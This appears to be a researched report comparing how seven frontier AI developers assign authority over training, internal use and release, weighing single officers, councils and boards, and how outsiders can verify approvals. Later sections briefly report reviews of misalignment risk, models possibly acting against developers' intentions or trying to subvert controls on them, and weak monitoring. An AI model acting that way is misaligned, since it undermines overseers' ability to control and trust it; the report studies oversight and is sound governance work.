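The next table gives the number of approvals each company would need at each moment. A group that decides together counts as one.

| Company | Continue training | Let staff use the model | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1† | 1† | 2†, or 4† if the competitor's model plays a major role |
| OpenAI | 0† | 1† | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | 2† |
| Microsoft | 0† | 0† | 1†, or 0† if the first rating is medium |
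| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 1†, or 0† if the evaluation team finds the model below the threshold |
| Meta | 0† | 1† | 1† |
| xAI | 1† | 1† | 1† |

Two companies would need approval to continue training the model, four to let staff use it, and all seven to release it if they found that it had reached a threshold. The frameworks therefore concentrate control at release, when the company has already paid for training and the product team has a date in mind.

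The scores are a poor guide to how hard it would be to go ahead. xAI scores one throughout because somebody must find the risk acceptable, but that could be the engineer who trained the model. OpenAI also scores one for release, but its approver holds a specific position, and a committee of directors can halt the release. Microsoft's score of one could mean several senior officers deciding together or a single delegate.

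A framework can require many approvals from people who are not independent of each other. Anthropic's four approvals come from the chief executive, the RSO, the board and the LTBT, but the LTBT's trustees elect a majority of the board. The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO. If the chief executive does, the four approvals might represent little more than two independent judgements. Google's two approvals could come from two bodies with the same members.

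Meta's count leaves out the Director, whose agreement is needed to assign the threshold but not to release the model. Counting the Director would make the process look stronger than it is, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and could approve the release over the Director's objection.

The count also excludes advisers whose views are hard to ignore. If OpenAI's chief executive released this model against the SAG's recommendation, there would be a record of it, and employees could ask for a summary. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group, which would raise OpenAI's count for release from one to two. But the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, so the second approval would not be fully independent either unless that rule changed too.

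The order changes if we count who could stop the release. At OpenAI, the chief executive could refuse, the SSC could halt the release and the board could reverse the decision. For an ordinary release at Anthropic, only the two officers have a stated power to refuse. Anthropic requires more approvals than OpenAI but gives fewer people or bodies the power to stop a release. This difference would matter most if OpenAI's directors were paying attention, because they have to act to stop a release.

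### Patterns across the seven frameworks

None of the frameworks names the person who makes the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assign it to specific posts, so an outsider can look up who held the post at the time, although OpenAI's chief executive may have designated someone else. Microsoft and Amazon assign it to groups of executives without listing the members. Google's framework refers only to a function, and xAI's does not identify one. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer, which would put it in the same group as Anthropic and Meta.

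The companies that name the decision-maker most clearly do not always have the strictest rules. xAI's condition on training is stricter than anything Anthropic or OpenAI would apply to this model, and Microsoft lets its executives approve only models rated low or medium after safeguards. A strict rule is hard to apply in a dispute like this one when the framework doesn't name who decides, because each side can claim the rule supports it and nobody has the authority to settle the matter.

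OpenAI, Meta and Google treat training and release separately. OpenAI and Meta add conditions on development only at their highest threshold. Google requires security during development but doesn't require misuse safeguards until external release. xAI applies one test to both, and Microsoft makes a general promise to pause. Anthropic gives the RSO a role in both decisions but ties neither to the biology threshold. Amazon's framework addresses approval only before deployment. If the five tests had shown a much more dangerous ability, such as helping experts create a new pathogen, OpenAI and Meta might have had to stop training, while Amazon's framework would still have required no approval to continue.

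A competitor's conduct adds decision-makers only at Anthropic. At Microsoft, it could lower the rating enough that no executive has to be involved. At OpenAI, Google and Meta, it can affect the evidence or the required safeguards, but the same people decide. xAI has no special rule about competitors, so whoever accepts the risk could presumably take the rival's model into account or ignore it.

The company could also end the experts' argument by changing the threshold. Anthropic would need its board's approval to do this. At Meta, the two officers who disagreed about the model could agree on a new definition, but they would have to publish their reasons. At OpenAI, the chief executive could approve the change after hearing from the SAG. Microsoft must publish a material revision within 30 days of adopting it, and the launch in this case is 28 days after the results. Microsoft could therefore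 change the definition on the day the results came in and release the model two days before it had to publish the change.

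## One officer, two officers, a council or the board: the case for each

A developer can give the final decision on a model to one executive, two officers who must agree, a council of senior staff, or its board of directors. No study has measured which of these leads to safer releases. The case for each therefore depends mostly on incentives, on who has the relevant information, and on experience in other industries.

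### The evidence on risk governance

The best-known template for dividing up risk management is the "three lines of defence", which is common in banking. In the first line, the managers who build and sell a product deal with its risks. In the second, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, a team that checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

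Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, looked for evidence that this template reduces risk and found no high-quality studies. Such studies are difficult because researchers can't randomly assign governance structures to companies, and companies apply the template so differently that they are hard to compare. Companies still use it widely. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the template said their organisation followed it.

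In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance scores ran from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. A framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would have scored 75%. One explanation they offer is that developers have been slow to adopt risk committees, risk officers and audit teams, which have existed for decades. The scores measure how closely a document follows established practice, and there is little evidence on how well that practice works. The scores also predate several current frameworks, including Meta's.

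Expert surveys have a different weakness. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). In April and May 2023, 51 replied, about half of whom worked at such companies, and some questions were optional.

| Practice | Experts who agreed | Experts who answered |
|---|---|---|
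| At least two people make critical decisions | 84% | 38 |
| The board has a risk committee | 81% | 37 |
| The company has a chief risk officer | 79% | 38 |
| An internal audit team reports to the board | 86% | 51 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 85% | – |

The experts liked almost everything on the list about as much, so these figures are weaker endorsements than they look. They were not asked to choose between the structures. They were also not asked whether a board should approve releases, because the risk committee in the question only oversees risk management. They answered in the spring of 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework.

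A later survey doesn't separate the options either. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Between 59% and 79%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that "risk-focused governance structures" would reduce it. That single item covered board risk committees, chief risk officers, approval by several parties, ethics boards and internal audit, so the results don't show which of them the experts had in mind. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure and that companies would carry it out well.

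### One executive

A single officer can act quickly, and everyone knows afterwards who made the decision. Speed helps safety as well as sales, because the developer may have to withdraw a model within hours. Clear responsibility also gives the officer a personal reason to ask hard questions before signing.

Schuett places ultimate responsibility for AI risk within a company with the executive in charge of research or product development. He advises against splitting it between two or more people because each may then feel less responsible. Critics of the three lines of defence model similarly argue that it can give a false sense of security when several people are in charge.

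The weakness is that a chief executive also answers for revenue and often owns a large stake in the company. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, two critics of the three lines of defence, who argue that managers have historically had incentives to choose profit over lower risk. A chief executive who has promised investors a launch date may sincerely read three passes out of five as reassuring, and can act on that reading without convincing anyone else.

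Accountability also requires someone who can hold the executive to account. If the directors learn about a release only from the person who approved it, they will struggle to judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

A company could avoid the conflict over revenue by giving the decision to a chief risk officer, the executive responsible for managing risk. But a chief risk officer normally challenges other people's decisions, so if they also made the final decision, someone else would need to challenge it.

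### Two officers

A second officer helps only if that officer would sometimes refuse when the first would approve. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly approve one dangerous model in five. If they judge independently, both will approve such a model only once in 25 cases, but if the second always follows the first, the rate stays at one in five. Independent judgment also holds back more safe models. If each officer would wrongly reject one in ten, the pair would hold back 19 in every hundred.

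Real officers fall somewhere between these extremes. They usually read the same report by the same staff, so they share its mistakes even if they think independently. Giving the second officer a separate source of information, such as direct access to the testers, may therefore improve decisions more than requiring a second signature does.

The power to appoint and dismiss is just as important. An officer whom the chief executive can replace at short notice will probably refuse only in extreme cases. Internal audit offers a model, because the head of audit reports to the board and is independent of senior management. A developer could adopt part of this model by requiring the board's consent to dismiss the second officer, which would add little burden and would not delay releases.

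The second officer's other duties can also make them less independent, because an officer who runs the safety programme and then approves its results is partly judging their own work. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, on a criterion where the median score was zero, but they could not tell whether the post belongs to the first line of defence, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them.

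Two officers may also rely on each other too much. The chief executive may assume the second officer has checked the safeguards, while the second officer assumes the chief executive has weighed the wider consequences. A framework can reduce this danger by requiring each officer to answer a different question in writing.

The 84% support for decisions by at least two people is weaker evidence for this arrangement than it seems. The survey's examples were deploying a model and changing training data, and the researchers discussed the practice under information security. Such two-person control mainly guards against a careless or malicious individual and does less to help two honest people judge an uncertain risk.

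### A council

No executive is likely to be an expert in virology, hacking and machine learning at once. A council can bring together specialists in all three, and its members take what they learn back to their teams. Ten people may also be harder to pressure than one.

Few companies let a committee of managers decide. Stelling and colleagues found that only G42, among the companies they scored, had a formal risk committee of managers. They gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group as a source of advice, but only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, partly because OpenAI's leadership can decide without it.

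*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) has the most detailed discussion of how to set up a council. It uses "ethics board" for any group, inside or outside a company, that is meant to promote ethical behaviour there. An internal group gets information more easily and understands how the company works. But management or the directors can disband it, its members risk their careers by objecting, and it can hardly make decisions that legally bind the company.

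A contract can make an external group's decisions binding, but a company that ignored them would face only a claim for breach of contract. Outsiders also take longer to learn what is going on, and few companies want to give up so much control. The only group found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram and has no say over AI models.

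These groups can be fragile. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations embarrassed Axon, but the members had no formal way to stop the plan.

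A council that makes the final decision can spread responsibility so widely that no member feels responsible. A member who votes with nine others to release a model can reasonably say that the outcome didn't depend on them. Other teams may also test less thoroughly because they expect the council to catch their mistakes. Recorded votes and a chair who must sign the decision would help. Requiring a very high majority or quorum can also leave the council unable to decide.

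Expertise is most useful for technical questions, but a virologist has no special authority on how much risk the public should bear. This is a good reason to let a council of experts decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and to give the decision on residual risk to someone who can be held responsible for it.

### The board

Directors can overrule the chief executive with less risk to their jobs than an employee would face. They also have a legal duty to supervise the company, and most don't depend on a particular launch for their careers.

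A board's main handicap is its limited information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that part-time directors rely on reports from the executives they are supposed to oversee, and that those executives may tell them what they want to hear. He cites the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. He adds that many details of the case are not public and that nobody can say what an audit team would have changed.

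An internal audit team would give directors a second source of information. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. The evidence for audit is somewhat better than for the three lines as a whole, though still thin. One survey of the heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but perceived risk may differ from actual risk. Auditors can also miss things, slow down the work or become too friendly with management.

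Directors would learn different things from different kinds of audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Governance audits cover who may decide, how staff escalate a problem and who can override whom. They cost the least and interfere least with releases, while model audits require scarce specialists and can hold up a launch. A board could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether executives followed the procedure, but would have to pay much more to find out whether the test results were right.

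The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assessing how well the company manages systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, as Gomez and colleagues explain. This keeps directors better informed without giving them the decision on any model.

A committee of directors could hold a special meeting for each model above a capability threshold, which weakens the objection that boards meet too rarely. Gomez and colleagues cite data from 2024 showing major model releases roughly 110 days apart, or about three a year, and a committee could keep up even if the pace has since doubled. It could not supervise every update or training run, which favours Williams and Freund's narrow proposal that the board approve only models above such a threshold.

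Board approval could become a formality. Directors who lack technical knowledge may accept whatever management recommends, and executives may cite the board's consent as a defence if something goes wrong. A board that asks for written objections as well as the recommendation is more likely to make a real decision.

### How the EU releases a batch of medicine

In the European Union, a medicine manufacturer can't release a batch for sale until a Qualified Person has certified it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives guidance on certification. According to its 2013 draft, the company that holds the authorisation to sell the medicine has ultimate responsibility for its safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime, while the Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring that the batch matches the authorisation and that the manufacturer followed the law and good manufacturing practice.

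The final version took effect in April 2016 and lists some duties that the Qualified Person must perform personally, according to the trade notice *Finally published*. Colleagues can do other tasks. *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?*, an article from the same trade body, explains that the Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality systems, but must have continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". The Qualified Person must withhold the certificate until they have that assurance.

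AI developers could copy the medicines rule on delegation, under which other people do much of the work but a named individual, the Qualified Person, must be satisfied with it before release. One person can't repeat every test on a frontier model, just as a Qualified Person can't inspect every stage of production. Microsoft's framework, by contrast, lets its executives delegate the decision itself.

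The comparison fails on the most important point, which is who judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A Qualified Person checks a batch of medicine against a specification that a regulator has already approved, so someone else has made that judgement. At an AI developer, the person who approves a release usually has to make it too, without an approved specification to work from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question how to combine very different risks into one decision on acceptability, and describes methods for building safety cases as still at an early stage. An officer could certify that staff had run the required tests, but not yet that a model meets an agreed standard of safety.

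Batches of a medicine are also supposed to be identical, whereas each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. And once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty batch.

Even in medicine, formal authority does not settle the question of independence. When the Commission began revising the annex in 2011, the consultancy NSF International reported strong demand for guidance on the Qualified Person's position in the company and independence from the head of production. The Commission's concept paper excluded both topics from the annex's scope because they did not directly concern certification.

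### Does the chief executive prevail anyway?

A sceptic could argue that it matters little who formally makes the decision, because a determined chief executive will get their way under any arrangement. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, yet he soon returned and most of them left. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, even while its policy still committed it to do so. A chief executive may also control the shareholder votes or be able to rewrite the framework.

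Most decisions about models never lead to a direct contest, though the objection is right that a formal power can fail in one. A chief executive who needs a second signature has to persuade a colleague, and may accept a two-week delay or a stronger filter to avoid a fight. If no one else has to sign, a colleague who disagrees has to start the fight, which many people are unwilling to do.

The OpenAI board also took a much larger step than refusing a release. Dismissing a chief executive threatens the whole company, so employees and investors have strong reason to resist. Withholding approval from one model risks far less, and directors can do it again.

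A company can also build the two-officer rule into its software. One expert in the 2023 survey suggested controls that would prevent any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's process had found potentially harmful. If the release system requires two people's credentials, a chief executive who wants to bypass the second officer would have to order someone to change the system, and that person could refuse or report it.

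Under California's SB 53, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but an investigation could do more damage, at least where the framework names who must approve a release.

This reply is weakest where one person dominates both management and the board, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX. If xAI's framework required the directors' approval for a dangerous model, they would probably give it. They would still have to put their names to the decision, and some might hesitate if the safety staff had objected in writing.

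## How to check that the named decision-maker decided

A framework can name the officer who decides, but the developer might still release a model without that officer's approval. Outsiders almost never see the approval itself, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| System card or risk report | Who accepted responsibility, if it includes a name | Whether that person weighed the evidence or just signed |
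| Dates of approval and launch | Whether the approval came first | Very little, if the company gives only a publication date |
| Independent compliance review | Whether the company followed its procedure | Whether the decision was a good one |
| Reports from staff | A missing or late approval | That all was well, if nobody reports anything |

### Names and dates

A system card, which the developer usually publishes at launch, describes a model's tests and safeguards. It is the natural place to name the approver, but developers tend not to. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 and Google's account of Gemini 3 attribute the decision to "we", and Amazon's papers on its Nova models name no executive.

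Anthropic's Risk Reports are slightly better evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must approve each one, so publication implies that both did, but only if Anthropic followed its own rule, which is what a sceptic wants to check. Two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are good places to look for more evidence, one on changes to the governance of these reports and the other on the review before internal deployment.

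The timing of an approval is harder to establish. The August report covers February to July, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model released in the spring would have been in use for months before the report came out, so the two officers' approval of the report doesn't show that they approved the release beforehand. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the date they approved a release.

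An evaluation published after a launch, like Amazon's of Nova 2.0 Lite, may describe tests that staff finished before the launch, so its publication date can mislead. California's SB 53 helps a little because it requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model, but it doesn't require them to name the approver.

Developers could solve most of the problem of checking who decided by adding two lines to the system card. These would give the approver's name and post, the date of approval, the version of the framework they applied, and whether the advisers had recommended release.

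### Independent reviews of compliance

Anthropic has promised the most direct check. About once a year, it will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review will focus on procedure, "not substantive outcomes". That focus suits checking who made a decision, though it would be a poor test of whether a model is safe. A reviewer with access to the company's records could confirm that both officers approved a Risk Report, and find out when they did and how soon the directors received it.

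However, the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing this compliance review. Its detailed rules on reviewers' independence apply to outside reviews of Risk Reports, not to the compliance review. Outsiders may therefore know that a review should exist without learning who carried it out or what they found.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. None of the four concerned who had approved a model. The list is evidence that the company was willing to admit small failures, but a company's own review reveals only what its staff look for and choose to disclose.

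Outside testing is not a review of whether a developer followed its safety framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Testers examine the model and have no reason to check who approved its release, so a model could pass every such test and still be released without the required approval.

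### Whether staff can go around the decision-maker

Employees are the most likely to know that an approval was missing, so it is worth checking who receives their complaints. At Meta, every complaint will go to the company's governance function and to the two officers who make the decisions.

Anthropic's staff can choose who receives their reports of possible violations. The choices must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. That executive could be the chief executive, who shares the final decision with the RSO. Read literally, the rule could therefore limit an employee's choice to the two people who make the decision, although a complaint about the RSO's conduct must also reach a director. The choice may be wider in practice, since Anthropic added channels when it updated its internal reporting policy in February 2026. The update also gave employees a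 way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

SB 53 provides a fallback when a company's framework doesn't say how to check who made the decision. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations of the law. At least every quarter, developers must share these reports with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Directors could therefore learn that a chief executive had skipped a required step, though perhaps three months afterward.

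Outsiders can see only whether a channel exists. A lack of public complaints might mean that the company followed its rules, that it dealt with problems privately, or that people were afraid to complain. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned of such fear.

### What the deciders knew

Even a signed and dated approval does not show what information the signatories had. Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best public evidence on this, because the reviewers saw unpublished versions.

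In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, so they read much the same argument that the chief executive and the RSO had approved.

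Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

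The two officers therefore had access to less reassuring evidence than the public did when they approved the report. Their approval may still have been right, since METR reached the same conclusion about the level of risk. But a finding based on the models' limited abilities will soon be out of date, because each new model may have fewer limits. The officers would have to reassess the risk for every release, and they are not forced to do that by having to approve a report every three to six months.

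Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The review was also not designed to establish whether the officers had read or discussed the internal objections.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also disclosed that the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then retrospectively raised its estimate of that risk, though to no higher than "low". The officers apparently had not known about the gap, and had probably approved the February report on the assumption that the classifiers were working. A perfect record of who approved that report and when would not have revealed the error.

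METR has also looked twice at Anthropic's claims about automated research. In its original review, METR (2026) did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR had much better access to Anthropic's internal data but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

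*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. But METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in print several times, which makes the complaint about closeness less persuasive. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer can confirm who approved a release only if the company chooses to produce the record.

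### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whatever other developers did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Evaluators with this access could check an approval by asking to see the record of the decision and talking to the people who made it.

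OpenAI's first attempt is much narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with four organisations. A team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

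All four assignments concern models, tests and monitoring. None includes checking who approved a training run or a release, though an assessor might come across the answer. For example, Transluce's staff may read safety case documentation, and under OpenAI's September guidelines, the senior leaders review a safety case before deciding whether to veto a run.

If an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a run had gone ahead despite a veto, Apollo would have difficulty publishing it. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. This is a useful protection because a disclosed refusal would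 lead readers to ask why OpenAI declined.

That conversation might never happen, however, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

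Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the directors on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is the most promising term, because a source of information other than management could make the committee more willing to use its power to halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. It isn't allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so the committee will learn things about those models that the public won't.

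### What the outside scores measure

Several organisations have compared or scored the frameworks. Their results describe what a company has written about its decision-makers, but they are not evidence that those people made the decisions.

METR's *Common Elements* is the most useful source for finding a clause, because it sets the texts of twelve frameworks side by side without scoring them. Stelling and colleagues score the texts, which is more useful for ranking them. They put Anthropic first on governance, with 49%.

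The non-profit SaferAI rated developers' overall risk management in July 2025, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The scores by Stelling and colleagues come from the same group, so the two sets of results do not independently confirm each other.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is more recent and grades companies on much more than their frameworks. On decision-makers, its recommendations are more informative than its grades because they identify specific defects, such as the weak position of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

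All such scores go out of date quickly, so a score is worth quoting only with the version of the framework it describes. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 49% is a score for rules that no longer apply.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach a much harsher verdict than any of these scores in their academic paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They analysed what version 2 of the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and for whom. They found that it calls for evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in a standard catalogue, and that it allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

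The text supports much of the argument about the chief executive, because the person who approves a release also judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. It is hard to find a safeguard that OpenAI would have to apply if the chief executive sincerely thought it unnecessary.

The strongest counterexample is the framework's rule that development of a Critical model must halt, with no one exempt. But the chief executive decides when the halt ends, so the rule doesn't guarantee how long it lasts or that any particular protection will be in place when it ends.

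The board and the SSC can step in, which constrains the chief executive. Their power to do so does not guarantee any mitigation, but it makes a reckless decision easier to undo.

Most other developers would also find the paper's test hard to pass. Even at Meta and Microsoft, which set a fixed limit on the risk that remains after safeguards, the company's own staff assess whether a model meets it. When a company's own staff judge its safeguards, its framework can guarantee that someone makes the judgement but little about the result, so it matters a great deal who that person is and who can overrule them.

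### Ways around the decision-maker without a breach

A company can follow every rule in its framework and still keep a model from reaching the named decision-maker, or change what that person has to decide. The documented cases below show how this could happen, but none proves that a company intended to avoid its own rules.

**The company finds that the model has not reached a threshold.** In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the most immediate misalignment risks. Anthropic conceded that it was becoming difficult to rule out the threshold with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which served much of the requirement's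 purpose.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider can compare published test results with the wording of a threshold, but judging a close case like this one requires a reviewer who has seen the unpublished evidence.

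**The company treats the release as outside the rules.** In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and so would not get one. OpenAI may still have tested and approved the model in the usual way, since its statement was only about the system card. But outsiders lost the main record they could have used to check whether it did.

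Internal use can fall outside the rules in a similar way. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, has criticised Anthropic's legal compliance framework for containing no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied by defending the company's record. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, interprets it as defending the two frameworks on the ground that the company needs flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could start using a risky model internally without the RSO's approval, and this would at most break its voluntary policy.

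**The company changes the framework first.** On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of protections. Under the old version, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to defend against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard.

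Anthropic called the revision minor, and the timing does not prove that the company would have failed the old test. The board also had to approve the change, so the directors had a say in the rule, though not in the release. Outsiders can detect this route more easily than the other two, because Anthropic publishes marked-up versions that show each change and its effective date. Readers can compare those dates with the launch dates. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's revised threshold for automated AI research took effect on 8 July, one week before the date of the models that METR examined.

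### When the government has the last word

The decision-maker named in a framework has the final say only within the company. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Nothing in Anthropic's policy could have kept the models available, whatever the chief executive, the RSO, the board or the trustees thought of the risk.

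OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government did not order the limit, and OpenAI's chief executive or a designee was still formally responsible for the decision. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models for almost three weeks, so it had good reason to agree.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that a licensing system exists in practice. The government can delay or withdraw a model, but it has not taken over the decision that the frameworks assign. If it doesn't object, the company must still decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

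These interventions also make a company's behaviour harder to interpret. A limited launch or sudden withdrawal used to suggest that someone inside the company doubted the safeguards, but it may now reflect intervention by the US government. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders may have to rely on the company's account of who made the decision.
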